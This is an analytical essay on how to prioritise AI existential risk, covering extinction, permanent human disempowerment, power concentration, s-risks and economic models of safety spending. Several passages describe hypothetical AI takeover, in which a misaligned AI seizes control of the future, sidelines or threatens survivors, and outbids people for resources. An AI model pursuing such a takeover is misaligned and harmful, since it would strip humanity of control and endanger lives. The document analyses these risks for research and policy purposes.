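Most forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI aren't tiny. The tournament's medians for 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. Extinction can also take priority over a lesser disaster without counting a vast future. To avoid the most extreme gambles, someone could count at most a trillion future lives, however long humanity might last. In the example of the disaster that kills half of humanity, the expected loss from extinction would still be nearly three times as large, even after counting two centuries of missing births.

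## What if people survive but lose control of their future?

People permanently losing control of their future can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because they cannot recover the way survivors of a war or a plague might. Whether it is as bad as extinction depends on who or what takes control, and on what one values.

### Three ways of losing control

An AI takeover could leave survivors in very different conditions. Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. In a comment on Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill instead expects that people would feel fairly content about losing control in most scenarios.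 Survivors could not remove the AI in either case.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests both because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay has been about 60% of GDP for over a century.

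If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Workers would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to master, so firms would turn to AI sooner. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. Citizens might seek legal protection, but the companies replacing them could spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion.

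People who lose control of their future could still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer through investments or a basic income while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. They count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

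*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock causes a breakdown from which society can't recover. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. A funder who looked at them one at a time would probably class each as a lesser risk. If the hypothesis is right, though, the value of preventing one harm depends on how many others have already happened.

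Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to expectations as well as events. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A public that expected AI to displace it might likewise organise against AI long before the displacement was complete. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that neither account gives it much of a role. He isn't wholly reassured by this, because he thinks conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions.

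Ordinary alignment research may do little to prevent a gradual loss of control. Even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions, the owners' combined decisions could leave most people without influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work of preventing it would have to address how society adopts AI and how people without jobs meet their needs.

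A small group could also seize power with the help of obedient AI, which could replace the soldiers and officials that a dictator would otherwise have to persuade. Hutchinson thinks this has become a more serious worry because AI is improving slowly enough for ambitious people to see what it could do for them and make plans, but perhaps too quickly for governments to stop them. Such a group would probably not cause extinction, since human rulers usually have a use for other people.

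A dictatorship with advanced AI might last far longer than any earlier one. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and Hutchinson notes that advanced AI might make rulers immortal, perhaps by copying their minds into computers. She still doubts that the effects would last for millions of years, because most attempts to shape the distant future fail and new technology has often upset the balance of power. A commenter, Ben Millwood, replied that people usually expect extinction risk to fall because humanity will spread through space. If spreading through space would protect the species, it might also protect its rulers' ideas and institutions.

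Concern about this third route, the concentration of human power through AI, has grown faster than funding to prevent it. MacAskill reports that it ranked first among nine priorities, just ahead of misaligned AI, in a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security, though he warns that the sample was tiny and probably biased. He also estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing this concentration of power. If so, an extra dollar might do more good if spent on the latter, even if a takeover by AI were the larger danger.

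### Does the death toll of a takeover matter?

Greenblatt thinks the death toll of an AI takeover should hardly affect what people do, because misaligned AI would control the future however many people died. In his view, someone who came to expect 25% of people to die rather than 90%, or put the chance of extinction at 10% rather than 90%, should do much the same things.

Whether he is right depends on what one counts as a loss. The table compares the two death tolls for a population of 8 billion. The first two rows measure losses in deaths or their equivalent.

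| What someone counts | Loss if 25% die | Loss if 90% die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lives of people now alive | 2 billion | 7.2 billion | 3.6 |
| The same, with loss of control half as bad as death for each survivor | 5 billion | 7.6 billion | 1.5 |
| The long-run future, if AI rule makes it worthless | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | About 1 |

A 3.6-fold difference in the death toll can change which programme is worth funding. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and another would save an expected 40 million people from pandemics at the same cost. The AI programme would save an expected 20 million lives on the lower death toll and 72 million on the higher one. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore choose the pandemic programme in the first case and the AI programme in the second.

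Greenblatt's claim also fails for people who care most that humanity continues in some form, even if only a small, protected group survives. For them, a takeover with a 90% chance of causing extinction is nine times as bad as one with a 10% chance.

The claim holds up well for longtermists. Whether people survive might be evidence of the AI's aims, because an AI that spared people might also build a somewhat better future. But suppose such an AI achieved 10% of what people could have achieved, and one that killed everyone achieved nothing. The expected loss once people lost control would then be 91% of the future's value if extinction was 10% likely, and 99% if it was 90% likely. That difference would rarely change what a longtermist should fund.

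The two groups do disagree about measures that make a takeover less deadly without preventing it. If such a measure saved a billion people, someone who counts present lives would value it enormously. A longtermist would think it did almost nothing for the future, though most longtermists also care about people alive now.

### Who guides the future

MacAskill extends the longtermist argument in a comment on Hutchinson's post, writing that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", not about whether there will be a long-term future at all. He thinks that if people lost control to AI, humans would more likely than not still exist after 2100, perhaps with a probability of 80% or more. He expects the AI to spread to other stars in essentially every case, whether or not humans survived.

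By this standard, a takeover could be worse than a plague that killed everyone, even if the takeover itself caused no deaths. The Earth would stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years after the plague, and MacAskill thinks another species would probably develop advanced technology in that time. If the chance of that were 60%, and the later civilisation did as well as ours would have done, the plague would destroy 40% of the long-run future's expected value. A takeover by an AI with worthless aims would destroy all of it. The 60% is invented, though, and nobody can check MacAskill's guess about evolution.

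MacAskill also estimates a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something meaningfully changes the long-run value of its civilisation. These figures alone can't settle priorities, because "meaningfully" doesn't specify the size of the change. A 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a 50% chance of losing 2%, so the second kind of event matters more only if it would typically change the future's value by more than 2%. Funders also need to know which actions would make the change a good one, and he grants that uncertainty about this lowers his second figure.

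Tristan Katz, another commenter, disputed the starting point because he thinks there are quite compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. If he is right, fewer people would survive a takeover than MacAskill expects. But the AI would still spread through space, so the argument about who guides the future would hold either way.

A deeper disagreement is whether humans have to guide the future for it to be good. In the discussion under MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), one reader cites an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the side of invading aliens, even if the aliens would be happier on Earth than people are. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would. Another reader found this chilling. Someone who agrees with Singer should fear a takeover by AI that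 feels nothing or suffers, but not necessarily one by AI that flourishes. Someone who values human self-government in itself would consider either a terrible loss.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Even if people keep control, they may use it badly. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on avoiding catastrophe and too little on what happens if they succeed. His model multiplies two numbers:

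Value of the future = S × F

MacAskill's model multiplies two numbers to estimate the future's expected value. S is the chance of "surviving" this century. F, for "flourishing", is how good the future would be on average if that happens, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. He illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

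The arithmetic is correct, but the 36 does not compare lesser harms with extinction, because MacAskill uses "surviving" to mean avoiding any event that locks in a future of almost no value. If an AI with worthless aims took over and spared everyone, humanity would not have survived in this sense. A human dictatorship could count as a failure of either kind, depending on how much value it left, so permanent disempowerment appears on both sides of the comparison. MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) to the essay admits that this division is unintuitive. The 72 points also include losses that few people would call a disaster, such as a pleasant society that never corrected a subtle moral mistake.

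The ratio of the two gains for any S and F is

[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

The next table applies it to MacAskill's figures and to some that his critics might prefer.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

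Seth Herd, who works on alignment, replied that survival is far too uncertain for the argument to work. He thinks nobody who studies alignment closely can justify putting the risk of disaster below 10%. MacAskill agrees that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. But with F at 10%, improving the future remains the larger problem unless the chance of survival is below 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it that low, though most of their critics would not.

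The figure for F is easier to attack, because it depends on a view about what makes a future good. MacAskill thinks a world free of poverty, war and disease might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, for example if it never created vast numbers of flourishing digital minds. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as any could set F at 90%, and securing survival would then be the larger problem. Comparing the future with the best imaginable one also means that a future in which people live wonderful lives can count as a 90% loss. Many people would not accept that this is comparable to extinction.

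MacAskill thinks the case is most likely to fail on tractability, meaning how much progress more work would bring. Ben West, another commenter, observed that interventions to improve the future are rarely as dependable as preventing extinction. Giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from abuse, but it could also end human control if they far outnumbered people. In the *Supplement*, MacAskill estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so he expects the two factors to roughly cancel out.

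They cancel out only if both fall at similar points in their ranges. MacAskill's estimates of the ratio in scale run from 1.9 to 9,801. At the least favourable end of every range, the next dollar is about a fifth as valuable when spent on flourishing as on survival, and at the most favourable end it is almost 100,000 times as valuable. Such a wide range can justify spending something to find out what works, which MacAskill also recommends, but a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

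He also argues that survival is less neglected because most people badly want not to die. On his view, people will fund efforts to prevent extinction as the danger becomes clearer, and the risk can stay high only through a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah answered that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. For example, people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of another cause first. Another participant added that AI developers might each act rationally and still produce a disaster, since one company's restraint doesn't stop the others.

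Part of MacAskill's case is harder to dismiss. A world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably in a bad state in other ways. He imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%, while in a badly run one they are 38% and 1%. On average the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as in his main example. But if safety work does prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance (19 in 20) that the world was badly run, and the expected value of F is only

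95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%

Preventing the catastrophe would then be worth about a fifth of what the average suggests. The numbers are invented, and MacAskill notes a possible correlation in the other direction, but they illustrate a good reason not to assume that preventing a catastrophe always saves a future of average value.

### Futures worse than extinction

The model gives extinction a value of zero and assumes that the future's average value is positive, which some people doubt. One participant in a forum debate on priorities, *Discussion Thread* (2025), judged the value of the future to be positive if civilisation survives, "but not robustly so". Others worry most about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI might create huge numbers of digital minds that suffer, or torture people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them, whereas extinction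 would at least end human suffering.

How much this matters depends on the probability of such a future and on how much weight suffering gets against happiness. Suppose survival leads to a good future 95% of the time and to an equally large amount of suffering 5% of the time. If the good future is worth 1 and suffering gets a weight of w, the expected value of survival is

0.95 − 0.05w

The expected value is positive for any weight below 19. In a footnote to *Introducing Better Futures*, Forethought's republication of his essay, MacAskill gives his own weight as roughly 4 to 10, and at 10 the expected value is 0.45. But if the chance of the terrible future were 10% instead of 5%, a weight of 10 would make it slightly negative. Small changes in a probability that nobody can measure could therefore decide whether survival is good on average. People who accept a negative answer don't have to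 favour extinction, since making the terrible future less likely would improve the expected value whatever weight they chose.

Concern about suffering also changes the case for preventing an AI takeover. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding criticises the common view that human control is good and AI control is bad. He argues that people have a long record of moral failings, and that competition could produce suffering whether people or AI are in charge. He cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering, who estimates only a 52% chance that human control of advanced AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. That is one person's estimate, but anyone who shared it and cared mainly about reducing suffering would see little reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

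Hutchinson disagrees, because she thinks the strongest arguments that s-risks are plausible involve failures of alignment rather than human rulers. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want to harm people, but also mentions threats as one way that survivors of a takeover could suffer something worse than death. If these writers are right, alignment research would reduce s-risks as well as the risk of losing control. MacAskill has doubts about work aimed specifically at s-risks, because he thinks terrible futures are less common than missed opportunities for good ones. He also notes that many people who tried to reduce s-risks concluded that they couldn't tell which actions would help.

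Vinding draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. He doubts that a pause in AI development would reduce suffering overall, and he would rather fund work on "worst-case" AI safety, which is meant to make the worst outcomes less likely even if people lose control.

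## How much spending can be justified by the lives of people now alive?

People who disagree about the distant future can still agree that the deaths of people now alive would be a terrible loss. Governments already put a price on preventing deaths, and a few economists have used it to estimate what reducing the danger from AI would be worth. Their estimates range from nothing to most of what humanity consumes. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much each dollar would reduce the danger, which nobody has measured.

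### The price of a small risk

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in return for certain death.

Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, or observe what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

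At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. The evidence for that rate comes from much smaller payments. Paying $1,000 for a little more safety hardly changes how someone lives, but paying $100,000 may mean selling their house. At the same rate, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have. The rate people pay to remove small risks therefore overstates what they could pay to remove large ones.

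Estimating the value of a life from the wages people accept for dangerous work may also leave out part of what makes mass death bad. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, since cancer is usually a worse way to die. They think the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. Workers who take dangerous jobs also expect their families to survive them, so their wages don't measure what they would pay to prevent a disaster that killed the whole family.

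### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Covid-19 convinced Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, that standard economics could address this question, which he had at first thought too open-ended. Faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) therefore treats extinction as a risk of death that people can pay to reduce.

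In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and "mitigation", spending that lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses the mixture that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the wellbeing the person gets from consuming c, and δ(x) is the risk that remains after they spend x on mitigation. V is the value of the rest of their life if they survive, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The person gives no weight to future generations.

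They should keep moving money into mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition to give

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The share of income spent on mitigation is s. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the $10 million divided by a year's consumption of $56,000, or about 180. As a cautious first guess, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

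The elasticity changes as people spend more, so the full model needs a curve that relates spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

The risk without spending is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1%. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk, and he sets φ at one half. He chooses the parameter a so that a full year's GDP, spread over the ten years, would remove half of the removable risk. With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

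| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
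| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because it takes less money to remove most of the risk. A nearer danger raises the yearly budget slightly, because there are fewer years in which to spend.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2% and lives worth between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, and in 65.1% it was to spend at least 1% of GDP. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65.1% isn't the probability that such spending is justified. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the mean rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

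In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether averaging is the right way to handle such uncertainty. He mentions that a planner could instead choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. That planner would spend more than one who averaged. But he also notes that people will learn more about the danger over time, which can be a reason to hold back some of the money.

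### Counting ten years of costs

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person each year, or $134,000 over the decade. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, so someone who values their life at that amount should not pay $134,000 for it.

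The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The formula includes the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but compares this benefit with the cost of giving up a single year's income. Including the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The recommendation of 15.8% would then apply to a 10% risk of extinction rather than a 1% risk, and the recommendation of 8.3% to a 5% risk.

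The correction also changes the level of risk below which people should spend nothing. In Jones's model the first dollar is worth spending only if

a × φ × δ₀ × 122 > 1

The 122 is the value of life, reduced from 180 because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives in ten years. If a is 6.93 and φ is one half, the risk has to exceed 0.24% to justify any spending. Counting the cost of all ten years replaces 122 with 12.2 and raises the threshold to about 2.4%. This corrected threshold falls between the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, which was 0.38%, and the AI experts', which was 3%. With the same correction, the best level of spending would also be zero in most runs of Jones's simulation, because none of them used a risk above 2%.

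The zeros depend on the assumed relationship between spending and risk, though. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and even the first dollar has little effect. Jones doesn't derive that rate from evidence about safety research. A field that has received little money may still have cheap and useful projects, which this curve leaves out.

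Jones's first guess is less affected. An elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at $10 million imply spending a total of $1,000 per person. For 330 million Americans, that is $330 billion, or $33 billion a year for ten years. The elasticity is also a guess, but this sum is at least consistent with the value of life he uses.

### Does a lesser disaster earn the same budget?

Jones applies his model only to extinction, but the person in it cares only about whether they themselves die. To that person, a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is as dangerous as a 1% chance of extinction:

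10% × 10% = 1% × 100% = 1%

The optimal budget in the model is therefore the same for both, as long as spending is equally effective at reducing either. This follows from Jones's formula, although he doesn't make the comparison himself.

The lesser disaster is slightly worse than extinction for a self-interested person, because they also have a 9% chance of living through it. Suppose each survivor would lose a fifth of their consumption for ten years, or $112,000 in total. Avoiding a 9% chance of that loss is worth about $10,000, on top of the $100,000 for removing the risk of death.

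Extinction can justify more spending than a lesser disaster only if future people count. In Jones's model, adding one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%, or from zero to about 4.9% when all ten years of costs are included. But if a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity also made the next generation a tenth smaller, the expected loss of future people would be the same as from extinction. Extinction is worse only if the generations born after a recovery count too.

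Two risks can also each be too small to justify spending but large enough together. Suppose extinction and lesser disasters each give a person a 1.5% risk of death. Both risks are below the corrected threshold of 2.4%, so neither alone justifies any spending in the model. If the same work reduced both, the combined risk of 3% would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year.

The calculation excludes harms that kill nobody. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment, a concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment from work. In principle, the model could include permanent disempowerment. If people thought it as bad as losing a fifth of the value of their remaining life, a 5% chance of it would count as much as a 1% risk of death. But researchers can't use wages in dangerous jobs to estimate what people would pay to keep control of their future, so they would have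 to ask them.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection, that work like Jones's never examines the incentives of a misaligned superintelligence and just assumes it would harm people. That is a reason to use a lower risk, which the model allows. If half of all such systems would leave people alone, the risk and the value of removing it would both fall by half.

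### Shulman and Thornley's smaller request

Shulman and Thornley ask for much less money and assume that it achieves more. Their $400 billion programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points and save an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which comes to $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the country pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount the benefit by 7% a year:

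$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, which exceeds the programme's $400 billion cost without counting anyone born later. The total benefit would still match the cost if the programme cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Jones's curve implies that the first $400 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of even their cautious estimate. Part of the difference arises because Shulman and Thornley's programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. But both analyses start from similar values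 of life, so most readers who find one result convincing and the other absurd will be disagreeing about how effective the spending would be.

AI accounts for little of the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. The whole package could therefore be worth funding even if its AI component is not. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate how much that $10 billion would have to achieve for different kinds of disaster, but their cautious assumptions can be used to do so.

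| Disaster that the $10 billion makes less likely | Cut in its probability needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 in 117,000 |
| Death of five people in nine | 1 in 65,000 |
| Death of one person in ten | 1 in 12,000 |
| $100 billion of damage in the United States, with no deaths | 1 in 5 |

Preventing the death of a tenth of humanity could therefore justify the AI budget, even without counting the risk of extinction, if $10 billion reduced the probability of such a disaster by 1 in 12,000. Preventing a single $100 billion accident probably couldn't, because the money would have to reduce its probability by about 20 percentage points. A programme that prevented many separate accidents would be easier to justify.

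Pandemics show how a harm short of extinction can justify a budget by itself. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the calculation can use a historical frequency. AI has no comparable record, so a case based on its lesser harms has to rely on forecasts.

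### Why longtermism would ask for more

Someone who thinks it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed would support more spending than this cost-benefit test justifies. According to Shulman and Thornley, a government that fully accepted that view might pay researchers large salaries to leave any field that slightly raised the risk of extinction, and build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents never met anyone outside. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict regulation could also delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject these sacrifices.

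They also think the extra sacrifice would achieve little. The most promising ways to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Later projects also achieve less once earlier ones have worked. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and a warning system would halve the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Either one alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

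This argument is convincing for disasters that kill people but weaker for permanent disempowerment, because a test based on deaths counts no benefit from preventing a loss of control that everyone survives. A longtermist might consider that work a high priority, while the cost-benefit test would justify funding it only if it also saved lives.

Shulman and Thornley's partial answer is that governments should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments as well as what they would pay for their own safety. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on that goal. Shulman and Thornley have refuges in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to protecting self-government if citizens valued it.

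### How much risk to accept in return for growth

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what to spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask whether it would be worth building at all. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares two futures. Without AI that can replace all human work, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI kills everyone at once.

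The result depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich someone already is. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, so enormous growth can add only so much. With a discount rate of 3%, the largest risks the planner would accept are:

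| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control.

Their 0.28% is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how rich people today are assumed to be. Recalculating their results shows that they fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes one extra year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones's figures value the average American's remaining 40 years at only 180 years' consumption, or about 4.5 years' consumption per year of life. At that value, the planner would accept a risk of about 20% instead of 0.28%.

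Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. They set risk aversion at 1 to keep the estimate low. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower that only to about 77%.

The 87.5% is a share of consumption in an economy that grows by 30% a year. A person who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be as rich as today within about seven years, and richer after that. The figure shows how valuable a safe version of that future would be, but not that people should give up seven-eighths of what they now have. It also includes no estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

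Growiec and Prettner also doubt that people's attitudes to their own deaths are a good guide to how bad extinction would be. People may accept risks to themselves because others will survive and have children, but extinction would leave no survivors. Lashkari similarly asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. If it is worse, preventing a 1% chance of extinction justifies more spending than preventing a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, even though each person's risk of death is the same.

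### Several catastrophes at once

People's willingness to pay to avert one disaster can't simply be added to their willingness to pay to avert another. If they would give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove the danger from AI and 50% to remove the danger of nuclear war, the total would be more than they have. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones cites, argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it is therefore a mistake to judge major catastrophes one at a time.

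Suppose a society faces three threats, and removing each would cost 30% of its original income. People's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, and removing any one threat is worth 0.5 on that scale.

| Threats removed | Consumption left | Cost in wellbeing of removing the latest one | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.39 | 0.5 |

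The society should fund only one of the projects, even though each passes a cost-benefit test when the others are unfunded. Paying for one leaves people poorer, so further spending would harm them more.

Reducing one danger can also raise the value of reducing another. If there were a 50% chance that a war would kill everyone next year, preventing a plague the year after would have only a 50% chance of helping anyone. Making the war less likely would raise the value of preventing the plague. Jones says his model can include other dangers in this way, but he expects them to change the result little as long as they are small.

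Both effects matter for budgets as large as Jones's or for dangers that are very likely, but they hardly matter for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.14% of American GDP a year. A government could fund it without becoming noticeably poorer or having to choose between reducing the risks from AI and those from pandemics.

### What the world spends now

EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an online reference site, puts actual world spending on AI safety in 2025 at $700 million to $1.25 billion. It attributes $400–700 million to the leading AI companies, $150–250 million to philanthropists, $100–200 million to governments and $50–100 million to universities. The total is unaudited, and the companies' share includes training chatbots on human ratings, which they would do anyway to make a better product, so only the order of magnitude is useful.

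Philanthropic spending appears to be rising fast. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The bulletin also notes that a running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in roughly the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year, though some of that may go to other causes. Older figures are far lower, such as the estimate of $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for work on catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

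| Basis | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Jones's published baseline, for the United States | $4.4 trillion |
| 1% of American GDP | $280 billion |
| Jones's first guess, spread over ten years | $33 billion |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme | Up to $1 billion |
| Estimated world spending on AI safety in 2025 | $0.7–1.25 billion |

The size of the shortfall therefore depends on which calculation one trusts. Jones's published baseline would require thousands of times as much as the world spends, and his first guess about 30 times as much. Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is about equal to the world total, but they proposed it for the American government alone. By the estimate above, all governments together spent at most $200 million in 2025, so even this proposal would multiply public spending at least fivefold. The budget is also only a list of projects they consider worthwhile,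 so the best total could be higher.

None of these calculations includes a limit on how fast the field can grow. In Jones's model, a dollar does the same good in the first year as in the ninth, and there are immediately enough useful projects for a budget of trillions. Olson (2026) suggests in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. New researchers need training, so a hundred times the money wouldn't produce a hundred times as many experienced researchers next year.

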